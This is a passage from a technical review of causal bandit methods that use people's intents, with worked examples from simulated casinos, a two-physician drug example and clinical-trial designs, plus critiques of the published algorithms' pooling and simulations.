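But it is wrong about intent as context. Someone who played machine 0 on the casino floor also intended to play it, so the record belongs under "intended 0, played 0". An engineer who sees this can give the records to an ordinary contextual bandit. Seeing it takes causal reasoning, and the researchers were right to claim that as a contribution. Apart from the shrinking, the algorithm that then runs on the casino floor is a contextual bandit with half of its counts already filled in.

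In a footnote, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl defend the distinction on other grounds. They say that not every variable is a legitimate context, and that deciding which ones qualify takes a deeper understanding of how the data arose than people usually have. This is a real concern for old records, where adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce bias. It matters less for the learner's own pulls. If the program picks machines by random draw, it can safely condition on anything it recorded before the pull, including intent.

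Another reviewer questioned the word "causal", since standard Thompson sampling also aims to maximise reward under intervention. The objection to the name is fair, because all three methods intervene when they pull an arm. The causal method differs mainly in how it uses data from people who made their own choices.

### Seeding and shrinking tested apart

The simulations in the main paper compared a method that had both additions with one that had neither, so they can't show which addition caused the improvement. Rawat tested the additions separately in the greedy casino, using 500 runs of 1,000 rounds. Scoring each choice by the machine's probability of paying out, instead of by the actual win or loss, removed most of the noise.

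| Method | Regret after 100 rounds | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.99 | 150.00 |
| Intent as context | 5.92 | 11.04 |
| Intent as context, with shrinking only | 4.13 | 6.23 |
| Intent as context, with seeding only | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| Causal (seeding and shrinking) | 1.17 | 1.21 |

The results for the three original methods agree closely with the 2015 figures and support the reviewer's suspicion about the data. Seeding alone reduces regret from 11.04 to 1.68, about 95% of the total improvement, and adding shrinking reduces it by another 0.47. Shrinking alone cuts regret by nearly half, but in the printed algorithm this step also relies on the records, because Q2 comes from them.

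Seeding has such a large effect because it removes the need to test the bad option. A seeded program starts with an estimated reward of 0.15 for following intent, so it rarely does so. A program that starts with empty counts must learn this separately for each intent, and each trial adds 0.30 to its expected regret. The seeded methods have almost finished learning by round 100, while intent as context accumulates nearly half of its regret after that.

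These figures make the shrinking look somewhat better than it is, because payouts in the greedy casino are so low that shrinking can do little harm there. A fairer test would include people whose own choices usually turn out well.

Rawat also tried a version that uses the two-option identity and extra randomised data to fill in the two remaining pairings before play starts. Its regret after 1,000 rounds was 0.19. The 2015 algorithm does not do this, although its inventors knew the identity.

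The reviewer who raised the data question had also complained that there was no code and that the only tests used two toy data sets. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl replied that an appendix contained more payout tables, designed to cover different relationships between the averages, and promised to release the code. Forney and Bareinboim provide the MATLAB script in *Simulation code for reference with MABUC article*. In all of these tests, however, the gamblers are simulated, and the program receives their intents without having to elicit them.

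### The cost of an irrelevant intent

Another reviewer asked what would happen in a classical bandit problem where intent was unrelated to the payouts. In that case, the intent-based rule ties with the best fixed arm once the program knows the average payouts. But while the program is still learning them, it loses some reward because tracking intent gives it more averages to estimate.

The cost arises because the program divides its data. The standard method uses every pull of machine 0 to estimate machine 0's payout. A method that conditions on intent keeps two estimates for machine 0, each based on only some of the pulls. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee give a formula that shows the effect, in a version of the rule for upper-confidence-bound learning, a bandit method that plays the arm with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty. After N pulls of an arm under a given intent, the bonus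 is

√(log(1/δ) / 2N),

where δ is a small error probability that the designer chooses. If two intents are equally common, each N is half as large as it would be without the split. The bonus is then about 1.4 times as large, and the program needs twice as many rounds to reach the same precision.

A theoretical bound on regret supports the same conclusion. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling with contexts, and its bound includes the entropy of the map from context to best action, which measures the learner's initial uncertainty about that map. With two arms and no context, the entropy is at most one bit. If the context is an intent with two possible values, there are four maps (always 0, always 1, follow the intent and reverse it), and the entropy can be as high as two bits. A designer who knew that intent was irrelevant could rule out following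 and reversing, which would lower the maximum to one bit again.

If the payout gap is fixed and Thompson sampling's regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, we can roughly estimate how much irrelevant intents increase regret. Splitting 1,000 rounds evenly between two such intents creates two learning problems of 500 rounds each, and the total regret is about 1.8 times as high. With ten equally common intents, it is almost seven times as high.

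The comparison changes when the methods start with old records. Without confounding, records of people's own choices are as good as trial results, so standard Thompson sampling can safely use all of them. The reviewer expected the causal method to do at least slightly worse in such a case, but with the shrinking it can do much worse. Suppose machine 0 pays out with probability 0.9 and machine 1 with probability 0.8 for everyone, half the gamblers intend to play each, and the records are long. The standard method, seeded with these records, plays machine 0 from the first round. The causal method has no data on how people who intend to play machine 1 would do on machine 0. Its estimate for that pairing starts at 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.7, so machine 0 never gets a high enough draw to be chosen. Half the gamblers stay on the worse machine, and the method wins about 50 fewer times in 1,000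 rounds. Without the shrinking, it would soon try machine 0 and switch.

Someone who doesn't know whether hidden factors are present has to weigh these losses against each other. Without the shrinking, the total loss from conditioning on a useless intent grows slowly and eventually becomes negligible per round, whereas ignoring a useful intent loses the same amount every round. In Rawat's simulation, using intent as context was already well ahead of the standard method after 100 rounds. But if intent adds only 0.005 wins per round and the extra learning loses five wins, it takes 1,000 rounds to break even. Conditioning on intent therefore makes most sense for systems that will run for a long time and have few options.

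The number of options matters because every option is also a possible intent. With two machines, the records cover two of the four pairings of intended and played machine, but with four machines they cover only four of sixteen. The 2015 algorithm also has no step for choosing among several alternatives to the intended machine, because with two machines there is only one.

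## Four slot machines: pooling watched, randomised and intent-specific results

In 2017, Forney and colleagues extended causal Thompson sampling to a casino with four slot machines. Their version also uses the results of a randomised trial, which the 2015 algorithm ignored.

### A casino with four machines

In the enlarged casino, either all four machines blink (B = 1) or none do (B = 0). Gamblers are again drunk (D = 1) or sober (D = 0), and all four combinations are equally common. A gambler's intent is X = B + 2D, so each combination leads to a different machine.

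| | Intended 0 (sober, quiet) | Intended 1 (sober, blinking) | Intended 2 (drunk, quiet) | Intended 3 (drunk, blinking) | Randomised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Machine 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Machine 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who choose for themselves win 20% of the time, whichever machine they choose. When a state investigator assigns machines at random, gamblers win 40% of the time, so the casino again passes a test that requires 30%. Under the intent-based rule, gamblers play the machine numbered one higher than the one they intended (or machine 0 if they intended machine 3), and they would win 60% of the time. An oracle that sees the drink and the lights could do no better, because in this casino each intent corresponds to exactly one combination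 of the two.

Going against one's first choice no longer determines which machine to play, because three others remain. A gambler who picks among those three at random wins (0.60 + 0.50 + 0.30)/3 ≈ 47% of the time. That is better than always playing the same machine, but well below the 60% win rate of the best of the three.

### What records and a trial leave open

The blending formula ties the different kinds of data together:

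E[Y_a] = Σ_i E[Y_a | i] · P(i).

The trial gives the left side. The records give the frequency of each intent, P(i), and the one term on the right where the intended and played machines match. With four machines, that leaves three unknowns per equation. For machine 0 the equation is

0.40 = 0.25 · (0.20 + E[Y_0 | 1] + E[Y_0 | 2] + E[Y_0 | 3]),

so the three missing payouts must add up to 1.40. They could be 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, as in the secret table, but they could also be 1.00, 0.40 and 0. Any one of them, taken alone, could lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

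K options have K² intent-specific averages. Records supply K of them and a trial adds K equations, which leaves K(K − 2) numbers undetermined (none for two options, eight for four and 80 for ten). Bareinboim and colleagues confirm that, with more than two options, watching and ordinary trials together cannot give the missing averages without further assumptions. Forney and colleagues mention one exception, where the recorded variables are enough to remove the confounding.

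The two sources still reveal something when combined. If everyone avoided their intended machine and picked one of the others at random, their average reward would be

(Σ_a E[Y_a] − E[Y]) / (K − 1) = (1.60 − 0.20)/3 ≈ 0.47.

The investigator could therefore have worked out, without asking anyone for their intent, that gamblers would gain overall by avoiding their first choice. But the data don't show which machine each gambler should play instead, or even that every group would gain. The same records and trial results could come from a casino where people drawn to machine 0 never win on the other three.

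### Randomising within each intent

In 2015, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl proposed randomising within each intent group, which estimates each entry in the table directly. For example, the share of wins among gamblers who intended to play machine 3 but were randomly assigned to machine 0 estimates E[Y_0 | 3].

Forney and colleagues prove that this works for any number of options. *Fusion ORL* (2023), a blog post about their paper, gives a proof. People left alone do what they intend, so grouping them by intent is the same as grouping them by what they would naturally have chosen. Intent comes before the final choice, so overriding the choice can't change a person's group. Within each group, the draw is unrelated to the hidden factors, so the gamblers sent to each machine have the same mix of those factors on average. Any lasting difference in their win rates must come from the machines.

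The 2015 intent procedure samples a counterfactual quantity directly, which many researchers had thought no experiment could do. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) start from that procedure in *Counterfactual Realizability* and work out which other counterfactual quantities an experimenter can sample directly. Their follow-up, *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026), studies what else researchers can infer from such data. *A Framework for Empirical Counterfactuals, or For All Intents, a Purpose*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, applies intent-specific randomisation to the design of clinical trials.

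Bareinboim and colleagues describe a simple version with two phases. The first N people get a random option, and everyone after them gets the option with the best average so far for their intent. For a version that uses upper confidence bounds and keeps adapting, they prove that regret against the best intent-based policy is at most

C · K · √(T log T),

where T is the number of rounds and C is a constant. The matching bound for a single bandit that ignores intent has √K in place of K. With four options the guarantee is therefore twice as loose, although it is a guarantee against a more demanding benchmark.

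As before, splitting the data by intent makes each estimate less precise. With 1,600 gamblers, each cell of the table gets about 100 plays, compared with 400 per machine in an ordinary trial, so its standard error is twice as large. Forney and colleagues therefore looked for ways to use each play to estimate more than one cell.

### Learning from the same machine under other intents

Their first method, *cross-intent learning*, solves the tying equation for one cell. For machine r and intent w,

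E[Y_r | w] = (E[Y_r] − Σ_{i≠w} E[Y_r | i] · P(i)) / P(w).

To estimate how machine 0 pays people who intended machine 3, the learner takes the trial's average for machine 0 and subtracts the contributions of the other three intents:

(0.40 − 0.25 · (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50)) / 0.25 = 0.60.

With two machines, every input to this calculation comes from the records or the trial. Here the 0.30 and the 0.50 have to come from the learner's own plays, which makes early estimates unstable. If early luck puts machine 0's estimated payout at 0.80 for both of those intents, the formula gives an impossible win rate of −0.20 for the remaining one. The learner also gets few chances to improve these inputs, because machine 0 is not the best choice for either intent and a good bandit method soon stops playing it there.

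### Learning from other machines under the same intent

The second method, *cross-arm learning*, tries to estimate machine r's payout for intent w from plays of a different machine, s, under the same intent. The tying equations for the two machines both contain P(w). Forney and colleagues solve each for P(w), set the results equal and rearrange:

E[Y_r | w] = (E[Y_r] − Σ_{i≠w} E[Y_r | i] · P(i)) · E[Y_s | w] / (E[Y_s] − Σ_{i≠w} E[Y_s | i] · P(i)).

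For machine 0 and intent 3, with machine 1 as the partner, the first bracket is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Machine 1 pays 0.50 under intent 3, and the denominator is 0.40 − 0.25 · (0.60 + 0.20 + 0.30) = 0.125. The result is 0.15 · 0.50/0.125 = 0.60, which is correct.

But machine 1 contributes nothing to this answer. By the tying equation for machine s, the denominator equals E[Y_s | w] · P(w). Substituting this into the formula cancels E[Y_s | w] and leaves

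(E[Y_r] − Σ_{i≠w} E[Y_r | i] · P(i)) / P(w),

which is the cross-intent formula. With exact inputs, the two methods are the same calculation.

With estimated inputs, the cross-arm and cross-intent estimates for machine r can differ, but the difference has nothing to do with how well machine r pays. The cross-arm estimate is the cross-intent estimate multiplied by the ratio of machine s's direct estimate to machine s's cross-intent estimate. The true value of that ratio is 1. If an unlucky run on machine 1 under intent 3 lowers its estimated payout there from 0.50 to 0.40, the cross-arm estimate for machine 0 falls from 0.60 to 0.48, even with no new data on machine 0.

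The plays of machine s indirectly measure P(w), the share of people with intent w, which the learner already knows from the records and from the intents it notes every round. The indirect measurement can also make the estimate extremely large if the denominator is close to zero. This happens if the learner overestimates machine 1's payouts as 0.80 under intent 0 and 0.60 under intent 2.

### Averaging estimates that share their errors

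For each cell, the learner now has a direct estimate from its own plays, a cross-intent estimate, and a cross-arm estimate that pools results from several partner machines. Forney and colleagues combine the three estimates by *inverse-variance weighting*, which weights each estimate by one divided by its variance. If one estimate is 0.50 with variance 0.01 and another is 0.60 with variance 0.0025, their weights are 100 and 400, and combining the two gives 0.58.

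This is the most precise weighted average when the estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent. Here the errors are not independent, because the cross-intent and cross-arm estimates share inputs. Suppose the learner estimates machine 0's payout under intent 1 as 0.40 instead of the true 0.30, and everything else is exact. The cross-intent estimate for intent 3 then falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and so does the cross-arm estimate, whichever partner machine the learner uses. These estimates agree because they share the same error. If the direct estimate is a correct 0.60 and all weights are equal, averaging it with the cross-intent estimate gives 0.55, and adding the cross-arm estimate lowers the average further, to 0.53.

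If the weights accounted for the inputs the estimates share, the cross-arm estimate would get almost no weight, because it is the cross-intent estimate with extra noise.

The variances are also too low. Forney and colleagues assign the cross-intent estimate the average variance of the cells that go into it. When all intents are equally common, the formula adds and subtracts those cells at full weight, so the estimate's true variance is the sum of theirs. With four machines, that is at least three times the assigned variance.

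Suppose the trial and the records are so large that their errors are negligible, and the learner has 100 plays of machine 0 under each of intents 1, 2 and 3. The direct estimate for intent 3 has a variance of 0.0024. The cross-intent estimate has a variance of 0.0046, but pooling uses a value of about 0.0015 instead. If only these two estimates are pooled, the less precise one gets 61% of the weight when it should get 34%. Pooling still reduces the standard error from 0.049 to 0.046, but correct weights would reduce it to 0.040.

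The error is much larger for rare intents, because the assigned variance doesn't account for the division by P(w). If 5% of people have intent w and the rest are evenly split among the other three, the true variance is about 120 times the assigned variance. This larger error doesn't appear in the casino example because all the intents there are equally common.

### The simulations

Like the earlier algorithm, the new one draws a payout rate for each machine given the gambler's intent. But it then combines each draw with the cross-intent and cross-arm estimates, and picks the machine with the highest combined rate.

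Forney and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 3,000 rounds each in the four-machine casino and in a four-machine version of paradoxical switching. In the switching version, one machine has the highest randomised average, 0.50, but is the best choice only for people who already intended to play it. They compared the new algorithm with the three methods from the 2015 tests: standard Thompson sampling, intent as context and the earlier causal method.

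| Method | Greedy casino: mean regret | Paradoxical switching: mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier causal method | 65.04 | 64.70 |
| With pooling | 42.23 | 36.91 |

Pooling reduced regret by 35% in the casino and by 43% in paradoxical switching. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance (t = 13.25 and t = 22.43). Forney and colleagues also report significant improvements across a wide range of other payout tables.

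The improvement looks smaller when measured in wins. In the casino, an oracle would win about 1,800 times in 3,000 rounds. The earlier causal method won about 1,735 times and the new one about 1,758. A method that ignores intent wins at most 40% of the time, or about 1,200 times, so nearly all of the benefit comes from using intent. Pooling matters more when each mistake has serious consequences or there are few rounds to learn from.

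As in the 2015 tests of paradoxical switching, results varied more from run to run than luck in the plays can explain. The reported t value implies a standard deviation of about 38 in the casino, compared with about 27 for a player who always chose correctly.

The new algorithm uses the trial results and new formulas for combining data, and its main rival has neither, so comparing the two can't show how much each addition contributed. The trial results probably account for most of the gain, because they provide four equations that the rival lacks, while the cross-arm formula adds no information about payouts. A simpler version with only the direct and cross-intent estimates, properly weighted, would be a useful test.

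### When the learner differs from the people it watched

Forney and colleagues assume that the learner is *exchangeable* with the people it watched, meaning that the same circumstances would lead both to the same intent and that each option would pay both equally well. The learner can copy the records into its own table only if this assumption holds. The simulations meet it by design.

Suppose instead that the watched gamblers all carry loyalty cards, and that cardholders who choose machine 0 win with probability 0.70 rather than 0.20. Neither the learner nor the people in the trial have cards. The learner copies 0.70 into its cell for intending to play machine 0 and playing it. It then plays machine 0 whenever it intends to, and wins 20% of the time, although machine 1 would let it win 60% of the time.

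Cross-intent learning spreads the error to other cells. For people who intended machine 3, the learner now estimates machine 0's payout as

(0.40 − 0.25 · (0.70 + 0.30 + 0.50)) / 0.25 = 0.10,

although the true figure is 0.60 and machine 0 is their best choice. A learner that had kept the records out of its calculations would have made neither mistake.

The learner's own plays will eventually correct the first error, but this takes longer when the records are long. If the records contain 1,000 such plays, the learner must play machine 0 about 250 more times under that intent before its estimate for the machine drops below 0.60. It loses an average of 0.40 wins per play, or about 100 wins in total, which is more than twice the new algorithm's total regret in the simulated casino.

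The trial can also mislead a learner if its participants have a different mix of intents from the learner's. For example, a gambler who never drinks intends machine 0 half the time and machine 1 the other half. If the gambler combines these frequencies with the trial's average of 0.40, the estimate of machine 0's payout under intent 1 is (0.40 − 0.5 · 0.20)/0.5 = 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.30 for machine 2, assuming the gambler knows that it pays 0.50 under intent 0. The true payouts are 0.30 for machine 0 and 0.60 for machine 2. Using the casino's intent frequencies would avoid the error, but that calculation also needs the payouts under intents 2 and 3, and a sober gambler never has those intents.

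A learner can detect large mismatches by comparing its own results with the records. In 20 plays of machine 0 under intent 0, the gambler without a card would win about 4 times, rather than the 14 predicted from the records. Once the learner has direct estimates for the other cells, it can also use the tying equation as a check. With the cardholders' 0.70 included, machine 0's four payouts average 0.525, but its average in the trial was 0.40.

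Small mismatches are harder to deal with. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, study ordinary bandits that start with past data, and their result also applies within a single intent group. They construct two situations with identical records, which make option 1 look slightly better than option 2. The records are right in the first situation, but in the second, option 2 is slightly better. To benefit from the records in the first situation, a learner has to try option 2 less often than it would without them. It then tries option 2 too rarely to notice when it is in the second situation, where its regret grows faster than √T even with unlimited past data.

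Cheung and Lyu avoid the dilemma by requiring an extra input, an upper limit V on how far an option's average in the records can be from its average for the learner. Their algorithm calculates two upper confidence bounds for each option and uses the lower one. The first bound is based only on the learner's own plays, while the second also uses the records and adds an allowance for bias, equal to V multiplied by the records' share of the data. If V is 0.05 and 1,000 of the 1,100 observations come from the records, the allowance is about 0.045. If V is infinite, the algorithm uses only the learner's own plays.

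*Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) proves a similar impossibility result for learners that aim to identify the best option with a set level of confidence, as in a clinical trial. In both settings, the limit on the bias has to come from outside the data, for example from someone who knows how the watched people differ from those the learner will serve.

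## Two physicians whose choices reflect different hidden factors

The gamblers in each casino all respond to drink and lights in the same way, so one set of averages works for all of them. But two doctors can choose different drugs for the same patient because they respond to different things. *Counterfactual Randomization* (Forney and Bareinboim, 2019) extends the intent-based rule to this situation, using an invented example of two physicians. The first physician's intent does not help on its own, but it raises recovery by five percentage points when a clinic combines it with the second physician's.

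### Wealth, requests and two prescribing rules

Both physicians treat the same condition with either drug 0 or drug 1. Two unrecorded facts about the patient affect both the choice of drug and the patient's recovery. One is whether the patient is wealthier (S = 1) or poorer (S = 0), which physicians judge from appearance and small hints. The other is whether the patient requests a drug (R = 1), often because of an advertisement, or does not (R = 0). Requests can be associated with better health. Forney and Bareinboim suggest that people who see drug advertisements on a sports channel may exercise more. The four combinations of S and R are equally common.

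| | Poorer, no request | Poorer, request | Wealthier, no request | Wealthier, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery on drug 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Recovery on drug 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| First physician's intent | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second physician's intent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each row of recovery rates averages 0.70, so a randomised trial would find the drugs equally effective. (Poorer patients recover more often in this table, which sits oddly with the suggestion that wealthier patients eat better.)

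The first physician tries to accommodate requests and follows the rule X = S ⊕ R. Without a request, poorer patients get drug 0 and wealthier ones get drug 1, and a request switches the choice. The second physician knows about the influence of advertising and refuses to be swayed by it, and so follows the rule X = S.

Patients for whom the first physician intends drug 0 come from the outer columns. They recover 70% of the time on drug 0 and (90% + 50%)/2 = 70% of the time on drug 1. Patients for whom this physician intends drug 1 come from the inner columns, and they also recover 70% of the time on either drug. The observational, randomised and intent-specific averages are therefore all 70%. Both hidden factors affect the prescription and the recovery, but their effects cancel out within each intent. A physician who compared these records with the trial would see perfect agreement and might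 wrongly conclude that no hidden factor was at work.

The second physician's averages do differ:

| | Second physician intends drug 0 | Second physician intends drug 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery on drug 0 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Recovery on drug 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Without intervention, this physician cures 75% of the patients on drug 0 and 60% of those on drug 1, or 67.5% overall. Choosing the drug by coin flip would cure 70%. But the physician's choices are informative, because each group would do better on the other drug. Under the intent-based rule, the clinic reverses every prescription and cures (0.80 + 0.65)/2 = 72.5%. If the clinic knows only the first physician's intent, it can't cure more than 70%.

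### What the second opinion adds

Each column of the first table has a different pair of intents, so asking both physicians identifies the column, even if nobody knows that wealth and requests are the hidden factors. The best drugs in the four columns cure 90%, 80%, 70% and 70% of patients. The average is 77.5%, which is also the best that an oracle with access to both hidden factors could achieve.

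The resulting policy is to give drug 1 when the physicians agree and drug 0 when they disagree. Even when both intend drug 0, the patient should get drug 1, which cures 90% of such patients, compared with 70% for drug 0.

It works because the physicians disagree only about patients who made a request, and in this table the request alone determines which drug is better. The second physician ignores requests on principle, even though they should determine the prescription. A clinic that recorded requests could also reach 77.5% without a second opinion.

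A learner has to record which physician each intent came from. If it pooled the two physicians' patients and recorded only the intended drug, it would find that when the doctor intended drug 0, the average recovery rates were 72.5% on drug 0 and 75% on drug 1. When the doctor intended drug 1, the rates would be 67.5% on drug 0 and 65% on drug 1. The learner would therefore recommend reversing every prescription, which cures 72.5% of the second physician's patients but still only 70% of the first's.

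The clinic would also have to keep asking both physicians for their opinion on each new patient, even after the system has learned every average. Bareinboim and colleagues draw the same conclusion about human intuition in general. They would keep using it after learning is complete whenever it reflects relevant information.

### Why more opinions can help or hurt

Forney and Bareinboim state as a theorem that the best recovery rate given two intents is always at least as high as the best rate given one. As they word it, this applies to every combination of intents, which is too strong. Suppose patients with a certain first opinion recover 60% of the time on their best drug. A second opinion might separate them into sturdy patients, who recover 80% of the time, and frail ones, who recover 40% of the time. The frail patients' outlook has not become worse, but their best rate is now below 60%.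 What does hold is the average over second opinions:

Σ_j P(j | i) · max_a E[Y_a | i, j] ≥ max_a E[Y_a | i],

where i is the first physician's intent and j is the second's. The reason is the same as for a single intent: someone who knows j can always disregard it.

This assumes that the clinic knows the averages. With K drugs and m physicians, there are K^m combinations of intents, and the clinic needs an average for every drug under each combination. For two drugs, that means eight averages with two physicians and 2,048 with ten. If all combinations were equally common, a trial with 10,000 patients would have 1,250 patients for each average with two physicians, but only about five with ten. The standard error for a 70% recovery rate would rise from about 1.3 percentage points to more than 20, and the clinic would often pick the wrong drug.

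### Recording intent beside random assignment

To collect these averages, Forney and Bareinboim propose adding a step to an ordinary randomised trial. The investigators show each patient's pre-treatment information to a panel of physicians, who say what they would prescribe. The trial still assigns the drug at random. The physicians do not learn what the others on the panel said, which drug the patient received or how the patient fared.

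One patient then supplies several kinds of data. Take a poorer patient with a request, for whom the first physician intends drug 1 and the second intends drug 0. The coin flip gives drug 0, and the patient recovers. This recovery counts towards:

- the randomised average of drug 0
- the second physician's observational average, because the assigned drug matches that physician's intent
- the first physician's counterfactual average for drug 0 when the intent was drug 1
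- the average of drug 0 for this pair of intents, whose true value is 0.80

The panel's answers also show which physicians tend to agree.

A patient preference trial is an alternative that needs no panel. As Laurendeau and colleagues describe it, investigators randomly select some patients to receive the treatment they prefer and randomise the treatment of the rest. Investigators could do the same with physicians' preferences. With two drugs, the two-option identity would then give each physician's intent-specific averages. But only one physician can make the actual choice for a patient, so this design can't show how the drugs perform for each pair of opinions.

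Forney and Bareinboim say that investigators can collect intents even after a trial has ended, since an intent depends only on what was true before treatment. That is correct if the physicians see what they would have seen in the clinic. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), who studied intensive care in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, note that a hidden factor can influence a choice only if it is available to the decision-maker. An old trial file may not mention how wealthy a patient looked or what the patient asked for, so physicians who read only the file can't respond to those facts. If the file does mention them, a statistician can adjust for them directly.

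*Surgeon Recommendation and Outcomes of Decompression With vs Without Fusion* reports a spinal surgery trial with a similar structure. Investigators randomised patients between two operations without regard to the surgeons' preferences. They put each patient in an agreement or a disagreement group, depending on whether the assigned operation matched the surgeon's recommendation. Comparing the two groups shows whether following the surgeons' recommendations works better than doing the opposite. The intent-based rule would also require splitting each group by the operation the surgeon recommended.

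A trial can also leave out the patients for whom physicians most strongly prefer one treatment. *The impact of surgeon and patient treatment preferences* examines a trial of surgery for broken shoulders, in which surgeons excluded 17% of otherwise eligible patients because the surgeons preferred one treatment for them. Those patients had less complex fractures. Their surgeons had clear intents, but the trial did not randomly assign these patients to treatments, so its averages don't apply to such patients.

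### A test that works in one direction

The usual check for hidden factors compares an option's observational average with its randomised average. The first physician passes this check despite the confounding. Forney and Bareinboim's design allows a broader test. If any average for a combination of intents differs from the randomised average of the same drug,

E[Y_a | i_1, …, i_m] ≠ E[Y_a],

then some hidden factor affects both the physicians' choices and recovery. Without such a factor, the two sides would be equal, as they are for a single intent. In the example, patients for whom both physicians intend drug 0 recover 90% of the time on drug 1, compared with 70% in the trial as a whole.

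The second physician's own records, at 75% and 60%, would already have indicated confounding here. But the broader test can find confounding that every separate check misses. Suppose drug 0 cures 70% of all patients, while drug 1 cures 90% of those with S = R and 50% of the others. One physician prescribes according to S and another according to R. Each physician's intent-specific averages are all 70%, so neither would notice anything alone, even though drug 1 cures 90% of the patients on whom they agree.

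Finding no difference proves much less, because the effects of hidden factors may cancel out for every physician on the panel, as they do for the first physician. A physician with a different prescribing rule might still expose them. Differences can also arise by chance. If an analyst checks eight averages at the usual 5% significance level, close to a third of trials without any confounding will show at least one difference.

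Foster, Thomas and colleagues (2010), in *The relationship between patient and practitioner expectations and preferences and clinical outcomes*, report a real case in which intent made no detectable difference. Physiotherapists in Britain assessed 352 patients with knee osteoarthritis for a trial of exercise with or without acupuncture. They stated their preferred treatment for each patient during the telephone call in which the research centre randomised the patient. These preferences did not help explain the outcomes. The physiotherapists may have had no useful hidden information about these treatments, or the information may have cancelled out or had an effect too small to detect with 352 patients.

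If Foster and colleagues had found a difference, it would have been hard to interpret, because the physiotherapists also delivered the treatment. A therapist who dislikes the assigned treatment may deliver it with less confidence, so the patient may do worse. The therapist's preference would then affect recovery directly, even if it reflected no hidden fact about the patient. A panel that neither treats the patients nor learns their assignments avoids this problem.

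### Grouping physicians by agreement

Two physicians who follow the same prescribing rule give the same answer for every patient, so the second answer adds no information. Forney and Bareinboim therefore group physicians whose intents are perfectly correlated, and the system keeps one intent per group. With ten physicians of two types, the system then needs eight averages instead of 2,048.

Real physicians make occasional slips, so the system has to accept a correlation somewhat below 1 and take the most common answer in each group. Choosing the cut-off takes judgement, because a strict one separates physicians who differ only by accident, while a loose one may merge physicians who disagree about a small number of patients for whom the choice matters most. The criterion also separates two physicians who always disagree, even though either one's answer can be worked out from the other's.

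A system that starts advising a new clinic has no data on which physicians belong in the same group. It could collect that data during treatment, but Forney and Bareinboim consider it ethically dubious to give patients exploratory recommendations. They suggest starting with a calibration questionnaire, in which the new physicians say how they would treat a small number of patients from the earlier trial. The system then groups the physicians by their answers. If every group matches one from the trial, the system can use the trial's averages from the first patient on.

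Some cases make better questions than others. The two physicians in the example give the same answer for every patient without a request, so a questionnaire made up of such patients could not tell them apart. Forney and Bareinboim score each candidate case in three ways and add up the scores:

- *Consistency* is the share of physicians in a group who agreed with the group's majority about the case.
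- *Diversity* is one divided by the number of times the same combination of intents appears in the questionnaire.
- *Optimism* adds a point if the patient received the better drug and recovered, or received a worse one and did not.

### The simulation

Forney and Bareinboim tested the approach on simulated physicians who followed the two prescribing rules with 4% random error. They first simulated a trial with 10,000 patients and three physicians. The program correctly sorted the physicians into two groups, using a minimum correlation of 0.9. But if each physician names the wrong drug 4% of the time, two of the same type agree on 92% of patients and their correlation is only about 0.85, which is below that minimum. The program may have used the rate of agreement instead, or an "error" may have meant a random pick, which is right half the time.

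In the second stage, a system advised ten simulated physicians of the same two types on 10,000 patients. The researchers ran this simulation 1,000 times. All versions of the system used Thompson sampling, and regret is again relative to an oracle with access to the hidden factors.

| Method | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 153.52 | 49.48 |
| Grouping | 68.13 | 69.27 |
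| Grouping, 20 random calibration cases | 67.28 | 68.26 |
| Grouping, 20 selected calibration cases | 46.78 | 52.94 |

The oracle would cure about 7,750 patients. The system cured about 7,596 without grouping and 85 more with it. Using only the second physician's intent, even perfectly, would cure 7,250, so most of the benefit comes from consulting both types of physician.

Even without grouping, the system did far better than one would expect with 2,048 averages to learn. At a 4% error rate, all ten physicians follow their rules for about two thirds of patients, and those patients fall into four combinations of intents. The remaining third are spread over many rarer combinations, each of which the system must learn separately.

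Grouping lowered the mean but widened the spread. Chance in individual recoveries accounts for a standard deviation of about 41, so the grouped system must have learned much more slowly in some runs than in others, probably because it made early mistakes in sorting the physicians.

The 20 random cases made no measurable difference, since a gap of 0.85 is well within the simulation's margin of error. Selecting the cases reduced mean regret by about 20, which is much too large a gap to be chance (t = 7.50). But the program also adds the outcomes of the calibration cases to its counts. The optimism score favours patients who recovered on the better drug or failed to recover on the worse one, so the selected cases push the system towards the right answers before it treats anyone. The comparison can't separate this head start from any improvement in grouping.

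It is also a roundabout way to use the trial. Each of the trial's eight averages came from 1,250 patients, which was enough to identify the better drug for every pair of intents. The smallest true gap, ten percentage points, is more than five times its standard error. A system that sorted its physicians correctly and imported all of these results, as Forney and Bareinboim suggest for matching groups, should have had almost no regret. The simulated system instead started with the outcomes of only 20 of the trial's 10,000 patients.

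The physicians were simulated. They knew each patient's wealth and requests, including those of the patients in the questionnaire, and their errors did not depend on the patient. In his lecture notes, *Probabilistic Counterfactuals*, Forney says the applications of the trial design have been tested only in theory.

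## Intensive care: finding out what clinicians know that records omit

In the earlier simulations, the researchers gave the gamblers and physicians useful hidden information, but real clinicians might have none. Researchers have used hospital records to test whether clinicians' decisions reflect information missing from those records, and to try to identify that information.

### Swapping decisions between similar patients

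In *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), Alur, Laine and colleagues studied emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians must decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. A standard tool, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, uses nine inputs to rate the risk.

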